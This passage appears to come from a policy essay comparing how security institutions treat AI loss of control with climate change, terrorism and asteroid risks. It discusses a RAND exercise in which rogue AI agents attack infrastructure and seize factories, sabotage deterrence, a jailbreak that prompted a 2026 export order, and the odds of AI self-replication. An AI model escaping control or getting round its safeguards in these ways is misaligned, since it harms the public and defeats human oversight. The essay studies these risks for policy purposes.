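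Other scholars identify different obstacles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find existing accounts of failure over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing and ad hoc. They focus instead on people's sense of time, because warning of an existential threat implies that humanity's future may be finite. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, thinks nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm partly because of ontological security, roughly a state's need for a stable sense of identity. On this view, a government that regards technological leadership as part of the national identity might resist limits on AI even if its rivals accepted the same limits.

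Successful macrosecuritization may also be undesirable. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's programme would safeguard humanity or globalise power. For AI, exceptional measures taken in humanity's name could include surveillance of researchers or strikes on foreign data centres, and the strongest states would probably decide when to use them.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

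*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND tabletop exercise that began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The players had to advise the president how to respond to a crisis before they knew whether they faced a rival or a shared hazard.

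In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted other parts of the country, and there had been similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew the cause. In the second turn, set a week later, the government confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

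The players' advice depended on who or what had caused the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

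Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and collaborate closely with it at the same time. Joint containment would require each government to tell the other which of its networks were compromised, and a government that expected war would keep that secret. China would also have good reason to see an American mobilisation as preparation for an attack, and might then refuse to help. Because a week passed before the cause became clear, mistakenly mobilising against China in the first turn could have ruled out collaboration in the second.

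Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the starting assumptions. Suppose that either China or a rogue AI agent is responsible, and let q be the probability that it is China. Let A be the loss from failing to mobilise if China did it, and B the loss from failing to cooperate if it did not. Mobilising is the better choice when qA is greater than (1 − q)B, which means when

q > B / (A + B)

If failing to mobilise against China when it is responsible would do as much harm as mobilising against it when a rogue AI agent is responsible, officials should mobilise only if they think China is more likely than not to be responsible. If they judge the second harm to be a quarter of the first, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. American institutions have spent decades thinking about the harm a war over Taiwan would do and have barely begun to estimate the harm from failing to contain a rogue AI agent,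 so they could easily underestimate the second harm.

Players considered the possibility of a rogue AI agent. Once they knew the cause, players in all four sessions said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wished for a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up in advance. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres and strengthening defences for critical infrastructure.

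Players still fell back on familiar habits. They wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. They tried to counterattack the AI agent but did not know how best to do it, and their options ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted an analysis of the agent's psychology and motives. The request was reasonable, and it was also an attempt to fill in intent, the missing term in Singer's formula.

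The exercise is limited evidence about how governments behave. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The third session had one official among its 12 players, while all 11 players in the fourth were officials. Smith and colleagues report that players in every session debated who was responsible, so officials saw the problem too. RAND's scenario also had the government considering both military action against suspect states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. Players may have focused on the conflict between these responses partly because the scenario included both.

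In RAND's second scenario, Cyber Surprise, a rival state holds the dangerous capability. Officials know whom to spy on, threaten and negotiate with, so existing security institutions can use their usual methods. Those methods are much less useful in the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

In a real incident, a loss of control may be hard to separate from the actions of a rival. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI. Each addition gave participants a legitimate reason to turn back to a rival while they still did not know whether control had been lost. One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan,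 no manual" for any of these contingencies.

### How loss of control becomes a question about rivals

One way to interest security institutions in loss of control is to connect it to an adversary. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, takes this approach. It argues that a state trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it might dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, everyone could suffer. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and if necessary through physical strikes on data centres. Each state should expect sabotage and hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by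 analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The scheme treats loss of control as a serious risk and gives deterrence planners a government to deter, so a defence ministry could work on it with its existing staff. But this kind of deterrence can only work before control is lost, because threatening a government cannot stop a system that the government no longer controls. The scheme also focuses each ministry on foreign projects, although the system that escapes might belong to a domestic company.

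The scheme depends as well on what each side believes. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Robert Jervis points out that deterrence can fail when two sides disagree about how much harm one can inflict on the other, or how likely it is to do so. Governments would also need to agree roughly on how close a project was to superintelligence and how likely the AI was to escape control. A government confident in its own safeguards might see a rival's warning as an attempt to hold it back.

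In June 2026 the US government responded to a worry about AI models, in this case misuse rather than loss of control, with a rule about foreigners. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it a reversal of policy and reports that Anthropic thought it disproportionate.

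According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic wanted the order lifted when it gave this account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

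A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, regardless of nationality. Restricting access by nationality makes sense if officials mainly fear foreign spies and hackers, but they may have chosen export controls simply because the legal power was available and quick to use. Even then, the availability of that power fits the organisational explanation, since governments created export controls largely to keep technology from rivals.

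A user's nationality would not help predict a loss of control, because an agent started by an American could escape as easily as one started by a foreigner. A rule based on nationality could even make an escape harder to prevent by excluding people who test for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had worked with UK AISI, among others, to probe Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the order as Anthropic described it made no exception for British testers. The order did show that the US government could have a frontier model taken out of service at short notice, at least while the model was still on its developer's servers and the developer was willing to comply.

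## How defence and intelligence agencies came to treat climate change as a security threat

Between 1992 and 2021, American defence and intelligence agencies photographed sea ice from spy satellites, put rising seas into defence plans and wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. They did so even though no state intends climate change and no country desk covers it. Their interest was uneven, but anyone who attributes the neglect of a danger to the absence of an enemy has to explain why the agencies took an interest in this one at all.

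### Spy satellites and an imagined ice age

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter asked the CIA to consider declassifying satellite images that civilian scientists wanted, and the agency decided that the time was not right. Al Gore, then a senator, tried again in 1990, as the Cold War was ending and the CIA was looking for new roles. *The MEDEA Program*, a history by Baker and Zall, two of the program's founders, recounts that the CIA's director, Robert Gates, gave Gore a cautiously positive answer in January 1992. That October the agency set up a task force of about 70 environmental scientists with high-level security clearances, which later became a permanent advisory group called MEDEA.

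The scientists found that the satellites mostly photographed military and intelligence targets. The oceanographer Walter Munk said he needed pictures of the ocean to judge the satellites' value for oceanography. The agencies responded by taking about 1,800 images of "non-traditional targets" such as glaciers, forests and sea ice. In 1995 President Bill Clinton released more than 800,000 older images. MEDEA also helped American and Russian officials pool their Arctic records, which more than doubled the ocean data available to American scientists.

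Intelligence agencies can therefore collect information on a hazard that has no adversary behind it, and even share it with a former rival. But MEDEA's purpose was to help science, and its existence did not mean that the agencies saw climate change as a threat. In 1999 they produced their first National Intelligence Estimate (the intelligence community's most formal written judgement) on the environment. It dealt with pollution and waste in Russia and, according to *Inside the CIA's Decades-Long Climate "Spy" Campaign* (Santarsiero, 2025), did not mention climate change.

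MEDEA closed in 2001, under President George W. Bush, but satellites kept photographing Arctic sea ice for about eight years because nobody had cancelled the instructions. When MEDEA resumed in 2008, scientists found thousands of new images. The program then ran until 2015.

In 2003 Andrew Marshall, the head of the Pentagon's internal think tank, commissioned a study that did present climate change as a threat. In *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications*, Schwartz and Randall (2003) imagined that melting ice had shut down the ocean circulation that warms the North Atlantic. In their scenario, which they based on a cooling 8,200 years ago, average temperatures in northern Europe fell by up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit (about 3 degrees Celsius), drought lasted for most of a decade in important farming regions, and states fought over food, water and energy. They conceded that the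 risk was "quite possibly small", but argued that the consequences were dire enough to make it a national security concern. People who worry about losing control of AI often make the same kind of argument.

The argument had little influence. AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004) reported that Marshall himself called much of what the study predicted "still speculation". The study's scenario included a storm that made The Hague unliveable in 2007. Time's *The Lean Green Fighting Machine* (late 2007) cited that prediction as the kind of exaggeration that lets people dismiss the whole issue.

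Security officials sometimes prepare for disasters they consider unlikely. The United States spent billions of dollars preparing for a surprise Soviet missile attack, even though most planners considered one improbable. But that threat came from a known enemy with missiles, whereas Schwartz and Randall relied on evidence from a Greenland ice core.

### Retired officers and the "threat multiplier"

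Four years later, a group of 11 retired generals and admirals had much more success. The CNA Corporation, a research organisation with roots in naval analysis, convened them under Sherri Goodman, who had been the Pentagon's senior environmental official during the Clinton administration. Their report (CNA Corporation, 2007) called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens existing security problems without being an enemy itself.

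Suppose a drought ruins harvests in a poor country with a weak government. Food becomes scarce, people move in search of it, and the government cannot cope. Extremists exploit the disorder, and the United States sends aid or troops. A defence planner may know nothing about drought, but the later steps are ordinary military work.

The phrase also fitted the way institutions already ranked threats. If T is the danger that an unstable region poses and m is a multiplier greater than one, climate change raises the danger to

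m × T

By calling climate change a "threat multiplier", officials could keep their existing list of threats and rate some of them higher. Taken literally, the phrase leaves out harm to a stable country with no enemies, because multiplying a threat of zero still gives zero. The officers did not take it literally, and also warned of damage to American bases and of pressure on stable countries to accept refugees.

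Several of the officers had begun as sceptics. Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff who chaired the group, told Congress that he had doubted the threat until he heard from scientists and from business and government leaders. Joseph Prueher, who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, said much the same. Their briefers included the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and a serving intelligence official. Sullivan's answer to people who wanted certainty first was that commanders never have it and that waiting for it gets people hurt on the battlefield. The argument was probably more persuasive coming from a four-star general than from an environmental campaigner.

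Charles Wald, a retired Air Force general in the group, believed climate change was dangerous and wanted action on it. But he told senators that he ranked it fourth, behind terrorism, nuclear proliferation and energy security.

Brookings, the Washington think tank, saw a practical advantage in the CNA report's focus on probable near-term effects rather than more dangerous but less likely ones. This focus may explain why the report did better than the 2003 scenario, though much else had changed. Hurricane Katrina had struck New Orleans in 2005, Democrats had won control of Congress in 2006, and the CNA report carried the names of senior officers.

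### How climate change entered official documents

Congress obliged the agencies to consider climate change, a subject to which senior officers could only lend respectability. Senators John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat, added language to the defence authorisation act for 2008 that required the Pentagon to consider how climate change would affect its facilities, capabilities and missions. The intelligence agencies were already preparing their own study, and draft legislation in the spring of 2007 led them to upgrade it to a National Intelligence Assessment.

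In *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, Thomas Fingar (2008), who chaired the National Intelligence Council, told two House committees that the agencies did no climate research and did not try to judge the science. They adopted a mid-range projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, partly because the US government had already reviewed and accepted the panel's report. They combined it with information on water shortages, coastal populations and each state's ability to cope. Then they asked whether the effects by 2030 would reach the American homeland, an ally or an economic partner, whether disasters would use up American resources, and whether any element of national power would change significantly.

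These questions made a scientific forecast a subject for intelligence analysis, and the answers were moderate. Fingar judged that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030, and that the worst effects on the United States would be indirect. He expected some coastal bases to flood more often and thought repeated humanitarian missions could strain the military's transport and combat readiness. The Washington Times (2008) reported his estimate that storm surges endangered 63 coastal military facilities.

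The arrangement suited the agencies because others had already settled the science. An analyst who doubted the temperature projections could refer the question to the IPCC and continue assessing the effects on Bangladesh. But World Politics Review observed that the assignment had still drawn the agencies into a partisan dispute over whether climate change threatened national security at all.

The Pentagon responded to Warner and Clinton in its 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, a statement of its strategy published every four years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010) notes that no earlier review had directly addressed the threat. The Pentagon wrote that climate change alone does not cause conflict but "may act as an accelerant of instability", and it promised a comprehensive assessment of the risk to all its installations.

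The CIA opened a Center on Climate Change and National Security in 2009, when Leon Panetta was the agency's director. Republicans in Congress tried and failed to block its funding. Panetta left for the Pentagon in 2011, and the centre closed the following year. CNAS's *CIA Shutters Climate Center, But Continues its Work* (2012) quotes a former defence official as saying that after Panetta's departure "there wasn't a lot of love for this at the CIA".

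The agency said a team in its new economics and energy office would continue the work with essentially the same resources. Another official thought the change might improve the work, since most CIA analysts organise their thinking by country and region and would have to learn some climate science themselves. That is a reasonable defence of abolishing a specialist office, but it holds only if the regional analysts take up the subject. The episode suggests that a director can create an office for a shared hazard fairly easily, but that the office may not last long after he leaves. The CIA again gave climate change a place in its organisation in 2021, within a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, according to EBSCO (2023).

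That year the intelligence community also produced its first National Intelligence Estimate devoted to climate change, which President Joe Biden had ordered in his first week in office. The estimate, which looked ahead to 2040, covered disputes over who should cut emissions, tension over water and the Arctic, and instability in poor countries. Rod Schoonover, a former State Department analyst, thought it downplayed the risks. Santarsiero argues that the "threat multiplier" idea had come to constrain analysts. Fourteen years after the retired officers popularized it, analysts were still using it to trace effects on other countries, and they did not warn of "massive" impacts on Americans until the last page.

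### Bases and emissions

A common explanation for the military's concern about climate change is damage to its own property. The most expensive example is Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, where Hurricane Michael damaged nearly every building on 10 October 2018. The Air Force put the cost of rebuilding at about $5 billion, more than three times the inflation-adjusted loss that American planners use as the threshold for a national-level cyberattack.

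The damage to Tyndall came too late to explain the CNA report or the 2010 defence review. Before then, planners were concerned about the damage they expected. They knew that storms could wreck a base, because Hurricane Andrew had destroyed much of Homestead, another Florida air base, in 1992. A forecast of higher seas and stronger storms was enough for them to see where the next losses might occur. The damage to Tyndall later made it harder to dismiss the argument that climate change was a security threat, and the Air Force has since been rebuilding the base to withstand stronger winds and higher storm surges.

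Even this kind of preparation was slow. The Pentagon said in 2010 that it must assess all its installations, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon warns of climate change ‘threat multipliers’* quotes its promise, in a 2014 review, to complete a comprehensive assessment of them. Congress then required a report on vulnerable bases, in a defence act that Donald Trump signed in December 2017. In January 2019, the Pentagon reported that 53 of 79 priority installations already suffered recurrent flooding. This count came nearly nine years after the Pentagon first said it must assess its installations, and it covered only some of them.

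The US military changed its energy use for reasons that had little to do with carbon emissions. In Iraq, Major General Richard Zilmer of the Marines asked for solar panels and wind turbines so that fewer fuel convoys would have to cross insurgent territory. Kent Butts of the Army War College complained in 2007 that cost and security drove most such projects, and that the Defense Department had no general guidance to examine the climate itself.

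The retired officers had wanted the United States to set long-term targets for reducing greenhouse gas emissions as well as adapt to climate change, and Sullivan said that the challenge was to stabilise carbon in the atmosphere. Warner had more success in the Senate with adaptation than with cutting emissions. His amendment on military planning became law in January 2008, but his bill to cap emissions, which he and Senator Joseph Lieberman called America's Climate Security Act, failed that June when its supporters could not overcome a filibuster.

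One could hardly expect a defence ministry to settle a country's energy policy, since it controls only its own fuel, which accounts for a small share of national emissions. But the security argument was meant to persuade politicians as well as generals, and there is little sign that it persuaded enough of them. In terms of the three kinds of discounting, the argument changed what many officers believed and, more slowly, what the Pentagon did about its bases, but it did much less to reduce the hazard itself.

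### Deudney's objection and the replies

The political scientist Daniel Deudney had argued against treating environmental problems as national security threats in his 1990 paper *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*. He was answering writers such as Jessica Mathews, who wanted to broaden the definition of security to include the environment. His objections concerned the nature of environmental problems, the politics of nationalism and the likelihood of war.

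Deudney thought national security was about organised violence, in which outsiders intend harm. Pollution is mostly a side effect of ordinary life, and countries inflict much of it on themselves, so institutions built around secrecy and military force are poorly equipped to deal with it. He added that the term "security threat" stops being useful if people apply it to every cause of suffering.

He also warned environmentalists against borrowing the emotions people feel about war. Those emotions encourage people to divide the world into us and them, when environmental problems require them to think of themselves as sharing one planet. He doubted that environmental decline would cause many wars between states, partly because countries can usually buy resources more cheaply than they can conquer them.

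Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, gave the best-known reply to the last point. In 1994 he concluded from case studies that shortages of farmland, water and forests do contribute to violence, mostly within states. Fingar's assessment also rated conflict within states more likely than conflict between them. These findings do little to weaken Deudney's doubt about interstate war, but they show that his test was too strict for a government that sends troops to other countries' civil wars. The retired officers could also reply that a flooded naval base is a military problem whether or not there is a war.

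Deudney's worry about secrecy has held up fairly well. Federation of American Scientists (2011) criticised the CIA for apparently treating every document from its climate centre as a potential threat to national security. The 2008 assessment was still classified in February 2025, although it relied mainly on open sources. Santarsiero writes that Fingar attributed the classification to concern that countries named as vulnerable might use an American intelligence report to ask for more aid. The main counterevidence is MEDEA, which opened archives and brought Russian and American data together.

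There is less evidence that the security label made climate politics more nationalist. In 2007 James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, argued that American emission cuts would be pointless if China and India did not follow, but that argument does not depend on treating climate change as a security threat. Wald, the retired general, said it was "pretty immature" to refuse to act because China would not. Deudney's argument that security institutions are a poor fit for the problem is stronger. They took on disaster relief, unstable regions and their own buildings, which they already understood, but had little influence on the consumption that causes climate change.

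### The reversal since 2025

Trump's first administration was less consistent on climate change than its reputation suggests. The defence act he signed in 2017 called climate change a direct threat to national security, and intelligence chiefs kept including it in their annual threat assessments. But in 2019 the White House stopped Schoonover from submitting written testimony on the subject to the House Intelligence Committee, and he resigned.

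The second Trump administration went much further. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that had required the 2021 estimate. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, pointed out that the March 2025 threat assessment was the first since 2009 not to list climate change as a threat. When Senator Angus King asked why, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, replied that the assessment focused on the most critical direct threats, and said she did not recall ordering the omission.

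In the same month, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". He ordered officials to end climate planning programmes and remove the subject from mission statements. The National Security Strategy of November 2025 went further and rejected "the disastrous 'climate change' and 'Net Zero' ideologies". No change in climate science justified removing the subject.

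Hegseth's order still allowed officials to assess how weather affects operations and to make bases more resilient. The work most closely tied to military missions could therefore continue under a different name, while analysis of climate change as a danger in its own right lost official support within weeks. A security institution can take up a shared hazard that involves no enemy by treating it as a problem for its own missions, but a new government can drop any work it does not regard as part of those missions.

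The administration also cut staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and dismissed the scientists preparing the next national climate assessment. These cuts make it harder to defend the change using Rovner's case for leaving climate science to civilian bodies.

American allies have mostly kept climate change on their security agendas. Germany's foreign intelligence service helped produce a national climate risk assessment that the government published in February 2025. In January 2026, after a delay of some months, the British government released a national security assessment of biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, which treated both as threats to Britain's security and prosperity. Australia's intelligence analysts completed a climate risk assessment in 2022, but ministers declined to publish it.

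Britain's approach has survived changes of government before. By 2010 a serving rear admiral, Neil Morisetti, was its climate and energy security envoy. The Wilson Center's *Climate Change and Energy in Defense Doctrine* describes the role as shared between the defence and foreign ministries. Labour appointed Morisetti, and he stayed on under a Conservative prime minister. But both parties then supported cutting emissions, whereas in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The American approach did not survive a government opposed to climate policy, and Britain's has not yet faced one.

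## Acting on a risk that has never occurred

American agencies that studied climate change could consult decades of temperature measurements, and Air Force planners remembered what Hurricane Andrew had done to Homestead. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control of AI. AI systems have caused many small incidents, and in July 2026 some acted against real computer systems, but no publicly known event has reached the scale of a Bounded loss of control.

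An official who wants to prepare for a loss of control over AI has no past cases from which to estimate its probability or learn how it happens. After a plane crash, investigators work out what failed and in what order, and airlines use their findings to decide what to fix. The lack of such evidence also makes it hard to get funding. Defence ministries usually pay for equipment that meets a requirement, a written statement of something the forces must be able to do, and reviewers want proof of the need before they validate it. That proof usually comes from past attacks and intelligence on an enemy's weapons. If the official wants equipment to isolate a runaway AI agent, she can offer only scenarios and laboratory results, and a reviewer with 50 other proposals may reasonably give hers the lowest priority.

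### What ten quiet years can show

The reviewer might add that the absence of disasters is itself evidence of safety. It is, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of ten years without one is then (1 − p)¹⁰. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p that would make such a quiet run a one-in-twenty fluke:

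(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without a loss-of-control event are, on their own, consistent with any annual chance from zero to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For an event that costs $30 billion, the least costly scenario that Apollo Research priced, the expected loss could be anywhere from nothing to $7.8 billion a year, a range too wide to be much use to a budget officer. Lowering the upper limit to one per cent would take about 300 years without an event.

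Even this limit assumes that every year is alike. That is reasonable for floods on an undammed river but not for frontier AI, because developers release more capable systems every year. No AI system of 2016 could have copied itself to rented servers and kept running there, so a quiet 2016 is no evidence about systems that might. If only the past two years' systems resemble next year's closely enough to count, the exponent changes from 1/10 to 1/2 and the limit rises to 78 per cent. If next year's systems can do something dangerous that none of their predecessors could, no quiet year counts and there is no limit. Better safeguards may also reduce the danger, but quiet years with older systems would not be evidence of that either.

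A Strict loss of control could happen only once, so nobody will ever have a base rate for it.

### Initial occurrence syndrome

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy gave the name "initial occurrence syndrome" to the habit of dismissing a prediction because nothing similar has happened before. Clarke coordinated counterterrorism in the White House under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, and Eddy is also a former National Security Council official. They examined seven past disasters that an expert with good data had foreseen and that decision-makers had failed to act on. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and drew up 24 factors for recognising the next one. These factors include initial occurrence, crowded agendas, responsibility spread among many officials, and decision-makers who lack the expertise to understand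 the data. The second half of the book covers seven possible future catastrophes, including AI and asteroid impacts.

Clarke gave Big Think the example of Robert Ford, the American ambassador in Damascus. Ford warned that if the United States did not help the Syrian opposition, a new terrorist organisation might seize a large territory in Syria and Iraq, including cities of more than a million people. No terrorist group had ever governed cities that large, and officials in Washington thought he was exaggerating. Israeli, Jordanian, British and German experts did not see the danger either. According to MIT News, Clarke told an audience at MIT that decision-makers who receive a warning ask which other experts agree. They therefore have two reasons to doubt a lone expert who predicts something unprecedented, because it has never happened and no other expert expects it.

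Clarke saw the same pattern in the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, but these examples fit his idea less well. A hurricane had flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, and tsunamis have struck Japan's coast for centuries. If officials ignored warnings about dangers that had occurred before, novelty cannot have been their only reason. The cost of better flood defences may have mattered more.

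Garber (2017), reviewing Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings*, complained that the book doesn't explain how to rank a Cassandra's warning against the threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A national security council has to make this choice, because its members have little time left after dealing with rival states.

### What officials imagined before September 2001

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 listed imagination first among four kinds of government failure. Yet *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, describes several officials who had imagined something similar. In 1998 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a stolen Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. In 1999 aviation security analysts considered a "suicide hijacking operation" and judged it unlikely because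 it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Someone planning an air defence exercise suggested a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

The agencies did not turn these scenarios into practical tasks. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise. They think through how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would come first, collect intelligence on those signs and plan defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not do this for attacks with aircraft, so nobody had told collectors to watch for suspicious flight students. In August 2001, Zacarias Moussaoui was arrested after behaving suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. The news reached the director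 of central intelligence but changed nothing. The commission conceded that before any such attack, a costly change to American air defences "would have been a tough sell".

The commission also found that the agencies did apply the method to al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda had never carried out a nuclear attack, but it had used a boat in a suicide attack on the USS Cole, and the commission thought it a short step from there to using an aircraft. This counts against novelty as the main explanation, because the agencies paid more systematic attention to the kind of attack with less precedent. They probably did so because governments had worried about weapons of mass destruction for decades and already employed specialists in them.

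### Hindsight and false alarms

The American judge Richard Posner thought the commission had drawn too much from the missed clues. In a review excerpted in *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he wrote that hindsight makes it easy to identify lost opportunities and tempting to blame the system for them, when the real causes might have been bad luck, a skilful enemy and the difficulty of protecting an almost unlimited number of targets. The commissioners knew about the problem of hindsight, and quoted the Pearl Harbor historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who had written that relevant signals are much easier to see after the event. Clarke told them that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens or probably hundreds of thousands of warnings.

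The same difficulty affects *Warnings*, because Clarke and Eddy took their past cases from warnings that proved right. Suppose that 5 in every 100 expert warnings of an unprecedented disaster are sound, and that the profile of a Cassandra fits 80 per cent of the sound warnings and 40 per cent of the others. Officials who act on every warning that fits will then act on 4 sound ones and 38 unsound ones. This may still be worthwhile if precautions are cheap, but a study of only the 4 sound warnings would make the profile look far more reliable than it is.

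False alarms also make people less attentive. Anderson (2007) reports that Posner found a victim "lulled by false alarms" in many surprise attacks. There were many alarms about terrorism after 2001. The political scientist John Mueller recalls a late 2003 survey of more than 200 senior officials and executives, many of them security specialists. Almost three-quarters thought a major terrorist strike on the United States was likely before the end of 2004, and a similar number expected it to be worse than the 2001 attacks. No such attack came. This failed prediction shows that agreement among experienced practitioners can't replace a base rate, though one failure is a poor reason to reject the Institute for Security and Technology's survey on AI.

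### Nuclear terrorism and the one percent doctrine

Officials can act on dangers that have never occurred. No terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, yet after 2001 the United States government spent heavily on preventing nuclear terrorism, put radiation detectors at ports and border crossings, and in 2005 set up the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office.

The journalist Ron Suskind described the reasoning behind this policy in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a one per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Taken literally, the doctrine gives a one per cent risk 100 times its normal weight. A government that applied it to 100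 independent risks of that size would prepare for 100 disasters when it should expect only one on average. No government has the resources to treat every unlikely danger as certain, so officials have to choose which ones to treat that way.

The precautionary principle supports action against a possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Stern and Wiener point out that the US government had often criticised others for applying it to beef hormones, genetically modified food and climate change, but that the Bush administration then applied the same reasoning to terrorism when it argued for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its National Security Strategy promised to act against enemies "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of their attack. American leaders were evidently able to act on thin evidence, and they were more willing to do so when they had an enemy in mind.

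Posner, the commission's critic, made a similar argument for precaution. In *Posner forgets himself again*, Healy (2005) quotes Posner's reply to someone who thought cars were more dangerous than terrorists. Posner said that nobody could put a number on the chance of a nuclear attack on Washington, but that this did not mean the chance was small. Healy accused him of abandoning the cost-benefit methods that had made him famous. People who worry about losing control of AI often reason as Posner did and face much the same objection.

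Nuclear terrorism had partial precedents. American bombs had destroyed two cities in 1945, and terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, so officials only had to imagine terrorists with a nuclear weapon. The budgets also grew after a catastrophe, though not a nuclear one. Even so, Cheney's threshold for acting was only one per cent. The median respondent to the institute's survey put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, yet the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 ranked the risk of imperfect alignment below the risk of delay.

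### Asteroids

Governments have also prepared for asteroid impacts, which no enemy plans and which have caused no confirmed deaths in modern times. In 2013, a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people (NASA, 2025). The United States had begun paying astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids before that, in the 1990s.

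Astronomers can calculate how often asteroids strike, which made it possible to justify the expense of searching for them. They use counts of craters and known asteroids to estimate how many of each size will hit the Earth in a given period. Suppose that an asteroid able to do $1 trillion of damage hits once every 10,000 years. The expected loss is $100 million a year, which a legislator can compare with the price of a telescope even if no asteroid has ever killed anyone. The modest cost of searching and the support of scientists who wanted to study asteroids anyway presumably helped too.

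Astronomers can also calculate the danger from a single object. A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early estimates put it at 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. By late January the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed one per cent, a threshold that the responsible bodies had set in advance, so NASA notified other US agencies, the United Nations and an international group that plans space missions against asteroids. The NASA-coordinated International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) said in its first notice that the chance could rise to a couple of tens of per cent but would more likely fall back below one. The estimate reached 3.1 per cent in February. IAWN (2025) then reported that observations up to 23 February had reduced it to 0.004 per cent.

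The rise and sudden fall were an ordinary result of better measurement. If astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, and every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is one per cent. New observations shorten the line, and the chance rises while the Earth is still on it. When the line is 32 Earth-widths long, the chance is 3.1 per cent. Further observations usually shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. An expert whom SpaceDaily quoted during the alert expected this sequence.

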